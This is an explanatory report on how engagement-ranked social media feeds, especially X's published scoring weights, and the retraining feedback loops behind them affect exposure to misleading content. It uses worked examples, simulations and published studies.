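# Recommendation feedback loops and long-run exposure to misleading content

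## Ranked feeds, feedback loops and misleading content

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Social media companies use these systems to build the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that people see when they open an app. The predictions are based on records of past behaviour, and the feed influences later behaviour. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data or the people that determine its later output. Researchers and legislators have asked whether such loops expose people to more misleading content over months and years, meaning content that is false or likely to create a false belief.

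Twitter, now X, originally showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first, and introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a broader shift over two decades. Early platforms delivered what people had subscribed to. Resharing then let posts spread from one person's followers to the next. On the newest platforms, the best known being TikTok, software picks from everything available and the follow list matters little. Most companies mix these designs, and the newest-first list survives as the chronological feed, which researchers often use for comparison.

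### From request to retraining

X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so readers can trace a request through it. In the version X (2026) documented in May, the software first fetches the list of accounts the user follows and the user's recent engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies, reshares and watch time.

Next the system gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too much computation. One store supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and a retrieval model supplies posts from everyone else. The model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in the 2023 version of the system, a request drew roughly 1,500 candidates,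 about half from followed accounts. Filters then discard duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

A prediction model takes the candidates that remain and estimates, for each one, the probability of fifteen different actions. The user might like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, or mute, block or report that author. The rule that turns such predictions into the order of a feed is the ranking policy. X's rule is at heart a weighted sum:

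score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A second post, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 and ranks higher. If both weights were 1, the first post would rank higher. The company chooses the weights based on how much it values each reaction. In 2023, X set a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5. None of the fifteen actions rates whether a post is true, although a user who spots a falsehood may report it, and a predicted report lowers the score.

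The software then reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material before the feed appears.

As a user scrolls, the platform records what happens and uses the records in two ways. They quickly join the user's engagement history, which feeds the prediction model at the next request, so a feed can change before engineers retrain the model. More slowly, they accumulate as training data for later versions of the model. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that these records have gaps. People can respond only to posts they were shown, so a missing click may mean that they weren't interested or that they never saw the post, and posts near the top get attention whatever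 their merits. The records also omit the motive behind an action. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's ranking wrongly treated outrage as interest.

Other companies use the same sequence but optimise for somewhat different targets. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, and Facebook has used a weighted sum of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) compares five platforms on whether they favour active responses or passive watching, narrow or broad appeal, the familiar or the new, and recent or older material. A finding about X may therefore not apply to YouTube.

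The predictions are also not especially good for any one person. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The essay argues that these systems are powerful in the aggregate because they can find posts that will catch on with a large audience or a receptive niche.

A feed's output affects its later input in four ways. Responses to displayed posts become training data. Repeated display may also change users' interests. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model this possibility in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Users follow accounts they found through the feed, and those accounts' posts become candidates for later display. Finally, people who create and share posts adapt to what gets attention, which changes the posts available to everyone.

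### Exposure share and amplification

Exposure means what appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads or believes it. The plainest way to measure exposure to misleading content is as a share:

exposure share = misleading items shown ÷ all items shown

If 6 of the 100 posts in a feed are misleading, the exposure share is 6%. That figure leaves open how much the ranking contributed, since a person who follows a dozen conspiracy accounts will meet conspiracy theories under almost any ordering. Amplification is an attempt to isolate the contribution of ranking by comparison:

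amplification = exposure share under one policy ÷ exposure share under a baseline policy

A value above 1 means that the policy raises exposure relative to the baseline, and a value below 1 means that it lowers exposure. The same feed can therefore score above or below 1, depending on the baseline. Suppose the ranked feed shows a user 6 misleading posts in 100. If a chronological feed would have shown the same user 4, the ranked feed amplifies misleading content by a factor of 1.5. If a list of the platform's most popular posts would have shown 8, the factor is 0.75, which means the ranked feed cuts exposure by a quarter relative to that list.

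*The Myth of the Algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses which baselines might count as neutral. It notes that the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, exempted both chronological order and order of overall popularity. A court that took its baseline from that list could reach either verdict on the feed in the example, depending on which order it chose.

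Most studies of X use the chronological feed as their baseline. When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept a random group of users on the old feed, so comparing the two groups supports a causal claim about the ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared the reach of politicians' posts among ranked users with their reach in this control group of nearly two million daily active accounts. The chronological feed is not neutral, however. It favours accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. It can also contain a higher proportion of "borderline" content than a more sophisticated ranking would, according to *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022).

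Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can understate the ranking's effect over time, as *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows with a simulation. Its 100 accounts all drew their interests from the same distribution, but the ranking gave some of them a boost unrelated to relevance. In each of 50 rounds, users had a 5% chance of following each account they were shown. The researchers varied the boost and measured amplification against a chronological feed over the next five rounds. With a small boost, the favoured accounts looked de-amplified, and even a very large boost gave an amplification ratio barely above 1. By then those accounts had gained so many extra followers that the chronological feed was also full of their posts. The same could happen with low-quality publishers. If past recommendations won them followers, a comparison with today's chronological feed would count that gain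 as part of the baseline.

Studies also define amplification differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares how often a given kind of content appears in the For You and Following feeds of the same X account. It expresses the difference as a percentage, where 0% means the rates are equal. Because For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the difference reflects a change in which posts are eligible as well as in their order. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) measures how far personalisation moved each automated account's feed from its starting point. Its baseline is the early part of that feed, before videos matching the account's assigned interest become markedly more frequent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli and colleagues,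 2023) scores each account by subtracting its appearances in the chronological feed from its appearances in the engagement-ranked feed.

A ranked feed can reduce the share of misleading posts a user sees while increasing their number. For example, a user might read 100 posts in a chronological feed, 4 of them misleading, and 200 posts in a more absorbing ranked feed, 6 of them misleading. The share falls from 4% to 3%, but the number rises by half. Which measure to use depends on whether the concern is the mix of information a person sees or how often they encounter falsehoods. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a group that studies disinformation, describes algorithmic amplification as "poorly defined" across academia, civil society and industry, which seems fair.

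### Labelling sources instead of claims

All these measures depend on someone deciding which items are misleading. Ideally a fact-checker would examine each claim, but this is slow, and datasets built from fact-checkers' verdicts often hold only a few hundred or a few thousand items, according to *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022). Li and Gao observe that no verdict yet exists on a new post's claim when a platform recommends it, and that researchers have no agreed definition of misinformation at the level of a single claim.

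Most studies label publishers and count links to low-credibility sources as a stand-in for misleading content. A low-credibility source is a publisher or account that raters have judged to spread falsehoods repeatedly. The ratings often come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) follows the usual procedure of expanding the shortened links in a set of tweets, matching each destination to NewsGuard's database, and giving the tweet the site's score. The paper justifies using site scores on grounds of scale, and cites evidence that they are stable over time and agree with other sets of ratings.

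Studies that classify news by its source cannot assess text-only posts or false material outside the news. They mislabel true stories from unreliable outlets and false ones from reliable outlets. They also overlook accurate reporting that people use to mislead. In 2022 The Washington Post ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". This was true, and expected once the great majority of Americans had been vaccinated, but without that context it reads as evidence that the vaccines had failed. A source-level study would count every share of the article as reliable news. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) found that the people who shared it were disproportionately those who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable outlets.

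Goel and colleagues then tested whether the pattern was general. They took about 420,000 news links that a panel of US Twitter users shared between 2018 and 2021, and picked out the mainstream articles that the same people most often shared alongside "fake" news. Storylines common in false claims and unreliable outlets appeared significantly more often in those articles than in other articles from the same mainstream publishers. The result fits the idea that users borrow credible reporting to support misleading claims. It does not show that readers were misled, because a storyline that software extracts from an article, such as "vaccines harm people", is neither true nor false on its own.

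Studies that use source labels probably underestimate exposure to misleading content, because the labels miss so much of it, including text-only falsehoods. The effect on estimates of amplification is harder to predict. A study of links will understate amplification if the platform's ranking promotes text-only falsehoods more than links to unreliable websites, and overstate it if the ranking promotes them less.

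### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between "filter bubble" and "echo chamber", which people often use as synonyms. They trace "filter bubble" to Eli Pariser's 2011 work and use it only to mean that a recommender system selects limited content for each user. They trace "echo chamber" to Cass Sunstein, who in 2009 used it for heavy exposure to similar political opinions that reinforces a person's existing beliefs. They broaden that term to cover any interest that grows or shrinks through repeated exposure, so an echo chamber, unlike a filter bubble, involves a change in the person.

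Filter bubbles and echo chambers can each occur without the other. Someone whose feed carries only one party's posts is in a filter bubble, even if their views don't change. Members of a private group who strengthen each other's convictions are in an echo chamber, even if no ranking policy contributed to it. Usage varies, though. De Pasquale and colleagues call any environment in which users meet only opinions they agree with an echo chamber, whether or not those opinions harden.

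Neither term refers to accuracy. A feed limited to careful science reporting is a filter bubble, though it contains very little falsehood, and a politically diverse feed may be full of rumours. Some writers use "information health" to mean the overall quality of what a person sees over time, including its accuracy, its breadth and the reliability of its sources. A change to a ranking policy can improve one of these and worsen another.

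### Exposure, belief and supply

Exposure is also easy to confuse with its consequences, partly because the word "misinformation" is used in research on both. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the academic literature. An older line of psychology, associated with Elizabeth Loftus, studied how hearing something false affects a person's memory. Work since 2016 has more typically studied how falsehoods circulate on social media. The literature grew from 118 papers in 2011 to 3,380 in 2023.

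Exposure and belief need different evidence. Researchers can measure exposure from screens or platform logs, but to learn about belief they have to ask people before and after exposure. Changes in belief can also outlast the exposure. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, which Nature Asia (2026) summarises, switching on the For You algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after participants returned to a chronological feed. The experiment measured opinions rather than false beliefs, but it shows why researchers can't reliably infer a feed's past effects from its current contents.

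A third outcome is supply, or what people produce and post. US politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on recommendation algorithms. Such a shift reaches every user, including those who keep a chronological feed and those whose opinions never change. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand people will miss it, because the treatment and control groups see posts from the same supply.

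## How the scoring formula decides which posts spread

The scoring formula is the part of the feedback loop that a platform can change most quickly. Its weights are separate from the prediction model, so engineers can change them without retraining it, and X does so often. In 2023, X gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights it published in August 2026, the reply had dropped to 5.0 and the other two were unchanged.

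Suppose two posts compete for a place in one user's feed. The model predicts that the user has a 2% chance of replying to post A, a 20% chance of reposting it and a 40% chance of liking it. For post B the chances are 4%, 5% and 15%. With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

A = (13.5 × 0.02) + (1.0 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.67

B = (13.5 × 0.04) + (1.0 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.665

Post A ranks first by 0.005, although the user is twice as likely to reply to B. With a reply weight of 5.0 and nothing else changed, A's lead grows, with A scoring 0.50 and B scoring 0.325. With a reply weight above 13.75, B ranks first. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported that the first version of the formula X released valued a reply at 27 reposts, which would have given B 1.205 and A 0.94. The revision to 13.5 was therefore enough to put A ahead of B, with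 no change in the posts or the user.

### What the published weights show

The August 2026 list covers many more actions than these three. Social Media Today reports that copying a post's link carries a weight of about 20, a quote or a share by direct message about 5, and following the author about 4. Negative weights apply to a predicted report (−234), a mute (−59), a tap on "not interested" (−43) and a block (−31).

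*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities and that the formula doesn't subtract points for each report a post has received. Many people misread the weights by dividing 234, for a report, by 0.5, for a like, and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a very large weight to have any effect. If the model gave post A a 0.1% chance of a report, A would lose 0.234 points, and its score under the 2026 weights would fall from 0.50 to about 0.27, below B's.

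If the user and a post's author follow each other, the August code also raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20. Post B would score 0.925 if it came from such an account. After calculating the sum, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.

Any list of weights goes out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's reading of the early December 2026 release, reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

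A post's score also doesn't translate directly into the size of its audience. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but this doesn't mean two to four times the reach, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The gain could be smaller or larger, depending on which other posts are competing and how users respond once the post appears. X also withheld the trained models and the user data behind them, which limits what outsiders can learn about particular episodes. In 2024, false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out an attack spread on X as riots broke out in several UK towns. A year later, Amnesty International (2025) published a technical assessment of X's public ranking code. Such an assessment can establish which reactions the formula rewards,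 but not how many people saw the false claims because of the ranking.

### When likes and reposts substitute for replies

Li and Gao argue that adding the predictions together gives low-credibility sources an advantage, whatever the weights. In a weighted sum, a high enough probability of one reaction can make up for a low probability of another, a property they call engagement fungibility. Under the 2023 weights, 27 percentage points of like probability added as much to a post's score as one point of reply probability. Under the 2026 weights, ten points do. Li and Gao prove that any rule with a fixed exchange rate between reactions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Every choice of weights preserves the property, so a company that wants to remove it has to change the form of the rule.

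Li and Gao draw on a theory from psychology that divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. They class likes and reposts as fast, since each takes one click, and replies and quotes (reposts with the user's own comment added) as slow, since the user has to read the post and write something. Earlier research suggests that people share falsehoods with little deliberation. If so, posts from low-credibility sources should get a larger share of their engagement from fast reactions, and a weighted sum would let those reactions make up for missing replies.

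To check this, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the US presidential election, collected between May and November 2024, while X was running the 2023 system. They labelled posts by the websites they linked to, using a published list of unreliable sites and a hand-picked list of mainstream outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label. They then compared low-credibility and mainstream posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on the average low-credibility post, against 46.4% on the average mainstream post. The difference is in the predicted direction but small in absolute terms. Low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while mainstream posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Likes were almost identical.

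### Simulating a different formula

Outsiders can't change X's formula to see what happens, so Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained their own prediction model on the election posts to estimate each post's chances of getting a reply, a repost, a like and a quote. The model used 18 facts about each post, including its author's follower count, its length, whether it contained a link, and the time of day. X's 2023 model used several thousand, many of them about the viewer. Li and Gao's model had no information about the viewer or the post's wording, so it gave each post a single score, whereas X would give it a different score for each user.

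The simulator then gave each post exposure in proportion to its score and drew random numbers of replies, reposts, likes and quotes based on the predicted chances. Li and Gao adjusted the simulator until its reply counts resembled those in the real data. They ran 2,500 low-credibility posts and 2,500 mainstream posts through it 100 times under each scoring rule, holding everything else constant.

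The study's main measure is the credibility gap, defined as the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of mainstream posts. A rule "narrows" the gap when it shifts this difference against low-credibility posts and "widens" it when it shifts the difference in their favour. These terms are confusing because low-credibility posts were already behind, so "narrowing" the gap puts them further behind. Among 18,884 labelled original posts, those linking to low-credibility sources had received on average about a third as many impressions on X as those linking to mainstream outlets. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that X showed low-credibility posts to more people than mainstream ones. It addresses the narrower question of whether low-credibility posts would have fallen further behind under a different formula.

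Li and Gao first tested 2,083 settings covering the range of ways to divide the weight among the four actions, and 74.3% widened the gap. Even ignoring likes and reposts helped very little. The best setting put all the weight on quotes, which no platform is likely to do. Among settings that kept posts in nearly the same order as X's published formula, the best achieved about a quarter of the reduction from the rule Li and Gao propose instead.

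They also tested the 2026 weights and found no statistically significant change in the gap. The same cut in the reply weight greatly extended post A's lead over post B, but A and B were nearly tied and drew very different mixes of reactions. Few pairs of posts are like that, and the new weights barely changed the order across the whole simulated set. The test also raised the weight on quotes from 2.0 (Li and Gao's assumed figure for 2023) to 5.0, which offset part of the cut.

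### Requiring replies before likes count in full

The proposed rule is a gate. It multiplies a post's ordinary score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many replies and quotes the model expects:

gated score = additive score × σ((slow score − θ) ÷ 0.5)

The slow score is the part of the weighted sum that comes from replies and quotes. The threshold, θ, is 1 in the main version. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is one half when the slow score equals the threshold. A post keeps nearly all of its score if its slow score is well above the threshold, and loses most of its score if its slow score is well below.

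If nobody quotes either post, the 2023 weights give post A a slow score of 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.27. The multiplier is σ((0.27 − 1) ÷ 0.5) = σ(−1.46), or about 0.19, so A's score falls from 0.67 to about 0.13. Post B's slow score is 0.54 and its multiplier is about 0.28, so its score falls from 0.665 to about 0.19. Both posts lose most of their score, but B now ranks above A.

| Scoring rule | Post A | Post B | Ranks first |
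|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, reply weight 13.5 | 0.670 | 0.665 | A |
| Weighted sum, reply weight 5.0 | 0.500 | 0.325 | A |
| Gate, reply weight 13.5 | 0.126 | 0.190 | B |
| Gate, reply weight 5.0 | 0.071 | 0.055 | A |

In the last row, the reply weight is 5.0 and the threshold is unchanged. Both posts fall so far below the threshold that their multipliers are nearly equal, so A's larger initial score decides the order. A platform using the gate would therefore have to reset the threshold whenever it changed the weights.

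In the simulation, which held total exposure constant, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5.0% at a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% at a threshold of 2. These are relative changes, so if such posts made up 10% of exposure, an 8% cut would bring them down to 9.2%. The lost exposure went to mainstream posts. Expected engagement per exposure also rose, by about 17% at a threshold of 1, because the gate moved exposure towards posts with more predicted engagement of every kind. Li and Gao repeated the analysis with 46 variations in the data, the prediction model and the classification of reactions, and the gate moved exposure in the same direction every time.

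The direction of the effect is therefore well supported within the simulation, but the comparison with reweighting probably makes the gate look better than it is. The simulator divides every score by the median score before allocating exposure. The gate shrinks most scores, which lowers the median, so posts that clear the threshold receive more exposure. Li and Gao acknowledge this problem at high thresholds, so they report the gate's benefit as a share of a fixed total. Their figures for the 2,083 weight settings lack that correction.

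The gate might also change less on a real feed than in the simulation. The top 10% of posts were the same with or without the gate, and most of the reordering happened in the middle of the ranking. Li and Gao present this as an advantage because a platform would keep its most engaging posts. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X gathers a few thousand candidates for a request and displays 35. If the pattern held within one user's candidates, the gate would barely change the posts that person sees first. The simulation shows an effect because it gives some exposure to every post with a positive score, however low it ranks.

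Another limit of the gate is that it is not a misinformation detector, as Li and Gao acknowledge. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts, and the gate moved the posts rated misleading down slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in the collection's 851 posts with at least one Community Note, a fact-check that X users write and attach to a post. Nearly all of these posts were marked as misleading. They relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, possibly because people reply to posts they think are wrong. The gate would therefore have demoted them slightly less. Adding a small penalty based on a text classifier pushed misleading posts down further, but Li and Gao had only the 400 rated posts on which to train and test it.

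Finally, the study covers only one pass through the feedback loop. Li and Gao never retrained the prediction model on the engagement that the gated feed produced, and their simulated users and authors didn't adapt. On a real platform, a feed that favoured posts expected to get many replies would collect more replies, and the next version of the model would be trained on them. Whether the 8% cut would grow, shrink or disappear depends largely on what kind of replies those were.

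### Replies as a sign of thought or anger

Li and Gao classify a reply as slow because it takes effort, and their data give this some support. Replies made up a larger share of engagement on longer posts and on posts by authors who appeared on many users' lists. Reposts made up a larger share on posts with low-credibility links or a lot of capital letters, and a barely larger share on posts in angry or disgusted language. A reply that takes effort can still be an insult, though, and these data don't show why people replied.

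In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at what users reply to. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. The users installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds, and completed a survey of how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers compared these labels with each user's ranking of the values, using a correlation that runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

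People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the values that made a post more likely to reach the For You feed correlated negatively with the user's own, averaging −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. Posts that expressed conformity to rules, security or tradition did better in the ranking, and posts that expressed caring or dependability did worse.

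Users' likes and reposts don't explain this, because both tended to go to posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in the two parties. For replies, the correlations were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), so people replied to posts that clashed with their values about as readily as to posts that matched them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but under the 2023 weights a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a user argues with a post they disagree with, the model learns to predict more replies to such posts, and the feed shows more of them.

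The first half of that account, the mismatch between users' values and the ranking, is fairly well supported. A second study by the same team again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), although the correlation for Republicans became slightly positive. The second half is much less certain. The data on users' own reactions cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the result rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues didn't test how changing users' replies would affect their feeds, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. One other possible explanation is that Democrats see disagreeable posts simply because those posts are popular, since the posts with the most engagement across the platform were closer to Republican users' values.

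X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since given an account that fits the loop. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier says X responded by boosting predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large. Still, an executive responsible for the product had little reason to invent the problem, and his account is better evidence of how the ranking worked than 65 replies.

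The gate can hold back posts that people share without reading, but it also gives an advantage to posts that make people argue. This is a serious weakness if many replies are hostile. For example, post C, written to start a fight, might have a 10% chance of a reply and a 5% chance each of a repost and a like. Under the 2023 weighted sum, it scores 1.425, about twice as much as post B. Its slow score of 1.35 clears the threshold, so with the gate it keeps two-thirds of its score and ends at 0.95, five times as much as B. A thoughtful essay with the same predictions would get the same score.

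Li and Gao suggest that the gate would be hard to manipulate because replies take a lot of work to produce in bulk. Language models have sharply reduced that work. According to Mick, X's spam system already has labels for "fast reply spam" and "llm slop".

In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says its ranking doesn't count predicted replies for a post labelled as fishing for them. Mick reports that the December release looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates in each feed, but that one switch is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is in force. The labels require X to judge why a post attracts replies, which the gate was designed to avoid. A spam classifier may also miss posts that cause arguments without asking for a response.

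### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook had already tried giving more weight to comments. In 2018, it announced in "Bringing People Closer Together" that it would rank posts to favor deeper forms of engagement, such as reactions and comments. The change became known as "meaningful social interactions", after its target. Much like Li and Gao, the company reasoned that people who take the trouble to write to each other probably get more out of the platform than people who scroll and click.

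Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied which political posts attracted that kind of engagement. Posts about the opposing political side were particularly effective at drawing comments and reactions, above all the "angry" reaction, which was the most popular one in their data. They concluded that the 2018 change may have helped to promote hostility between political groups. This conclusion is tentative because they measured which posts drew reactions, not how Facebook's feeds changed. But their result shows how the policy could have backfired even if every prediction was accurate. When X published its formula in 2023, a former Facebook data scientist quoted by Messing immediately noticed that its weights resembled Facebook's.

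### What users do and what they say they want

People often react to things they would rather not see, and the trouble with replies is one example. Milli and colleagues found that users only slightly preferred posts from the engagement-ranked feed to posts from the chronological one, and were less likely to prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. Those posts tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that judged the formula by time spent would have considered it a success.

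People can enjoy something and still wish they had chosen differently. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If the same held on a large platform, a formula built on predicted reactions could raise engagement in the short term but lose users over several years, and short experiments would record only the gain.

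One alternative is to rank posts by what people say they care about. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a tool that labels the values expressed in each post and scores the post according to weights the user chooses. Across 188 feeds, the resulting order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Users could also end up seeing only values they agree with, which Epstein, who worked on both studies, told 404 Media would be "a very scary and dark reality". Other members of the team have suggested ranking posts by values shared across political divides. This is related to bridging-based ranking, which favours posts approved of by people who usually disagree.

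Matching posts to a user's values also does not screen out falsehoods. A parent who gives caring a high weight might see more warnings about dangers to children, including false ones, which can express care as well as true ones do.

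## How a recommender trained on its own output concentrates exposure

A scoring formula uses predictions from a model trained on engagement with earlier feeds. Li and Gao's simulation left out this part of the loop. Over months of retraining, small differences in early exposure can grow into large ones, even if nobody's interests change.

### Why clicks are a biased sample

Suppose a platform shows one video 900 times and another 100 times, and viewers click on each 5% of the time. The log will contain 45 clicks on the first and 5 on the second. A model that learned from click counts alone would rate the first video nine times as appealing, though viewers liked the two equally. This problem is called exposure bias, and it arises because click counts depend on both an item's appeal and how often the system showed it.

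Dividing clicks by showings would fix this example, and large platforms do predict the chance of engagement rather than a raw count. But click rates are still biased. The platform chose who saw each video, so a 5% click rate among people it expected to be interested is weak evidence of how everyone else would respond. Position bias, the extra attention that items get near the top of a feed, also distorts click rates. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) adds conformity bias, the tendency to go along with the majority, which can reinforce itself because each person who joins the majority makes it larger.

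Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, describe the underlying problem as confounding, meaning that the data can't separate two possible causes. A user who clicks on a vaccine rumour may like such rumours, or may have clicked because it was first in the feed. If the platform treats the click as evidence of taste, the next model will learn the previous model's ranking choices as if they were the user's preferences.

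One common result is popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that already have many interactions. Some films and news stories interest more people than others, so interactions would be somewhat unequal even without a recommender. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this the "natural bias" in the data, and the concern is the further inequality that a recommender adds.

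### Two posts competing for clicks

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how much luck can add to the concentration of exposure. An accurate post and a misleading post start with one click each. At every request, the system shows one of them, with a probability equal to its share of all clicks so far. Viewers are equally likely to click on either post when they see it.

The first new click is equally likely to go to either post. If the misleading post gets it, that post has two of the three clicks and a 2/3 chance of getting the next one. The chance that it gets both of the first two new clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that the accurate post gets both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one click each. The pattern continues, so after 100 new clicks the misleading post is as likely to have received 3 of them as 50 or 97. In the long run its share of exposure settles at a value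 between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The misleading post therefore has a one in ten chance of ending up with more than 90% of the exposure, even though nobody preferred it.

Now suppose viewers click on the misleading post 10% more often when they see it. Each post's clicks still grow in proportion to the clicks it already has, but the misleading post's growth rate is 1.1 times its rival's. If *a* is the misleading post's click count and *b* the accurate post's, this means that over time:

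b ≈ C × a^(1/1.1)

The constant C depends on luck in the early rounds. Since 1/1.1 is less than 1, *b* falls ever further behind *a*, and the misleading post's share tends to 1. But 1/1.1 is about 0.91, which is close to 1, so this takes a very long time. With C = 1, a typical value, the numbers are:

| Clicks on misleading post | Clicks on accurate post | Misleading post's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
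| 1,000 | 534 | 65% |
| 1 million | 285,000 | 78% |
| 31 billion | 3.5 billion | 90% |

Luck also matters for a long time. After a million total clicks, the accurate post still leads in roughly a fifth of runs. Most posts disappear from feeds long before that, so a small advantage in clicks does little for any one of them. It could do more for a publisher or topic that stays on the platform for years.

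These results depend on the rule for choosing what to show. If the system always showed the post with more past clicks, and chose at random in a tie, the first post to get a click would receive all the exposure from then on. That would be the misleading post 52% of the time (1.1 ÷ 2.1), only slightly more often than chance.

### What happens when the model keeps retraining

Chaney and colleagues simulated a richer version of this loop, in which 100 users with fixed preferences each picked one item per round and were more likely to pick items near the top of a recommended list. They compared ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that knew what every user would enjoy. When they trained an ordinary recommender only once, the choices of similar users overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, then fell back to the same level. When they retrained it every round, the overlap kept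 growing past that level for every method they tried except random recommendation. Users didn't enjoy their choices correspondingly more, and those who enjoyed theirs least had generally made choices that converged most with those of the user most similar to them.

User preferences were fixed in this simulation, so the convergence came entirely from what the system displayed and what it learned from the responses. If users of a real platform became more alike, that would therefore not prove that their tastes had changed. Other models let interests change, which adds a second feedback loop.

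Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, worked out how popularity bias accumulates. If recommended items are on average more popular than the items in the log by an amount θ, and users accept K recommendations, then a log of D interactions becomes more popular on average by:

K × θ ÷ (D + K)

With 1,000 interactions in the log, 100 accepted recommendations and a θ of 20, the average popularity of items in the log rises by 1.8. The next model trains on this updated log and recommends still more popular items, and the cycle repeats. The derivation assumes that θ is always positive, so it describes how the bias builds up but not whether a given recommender has it.

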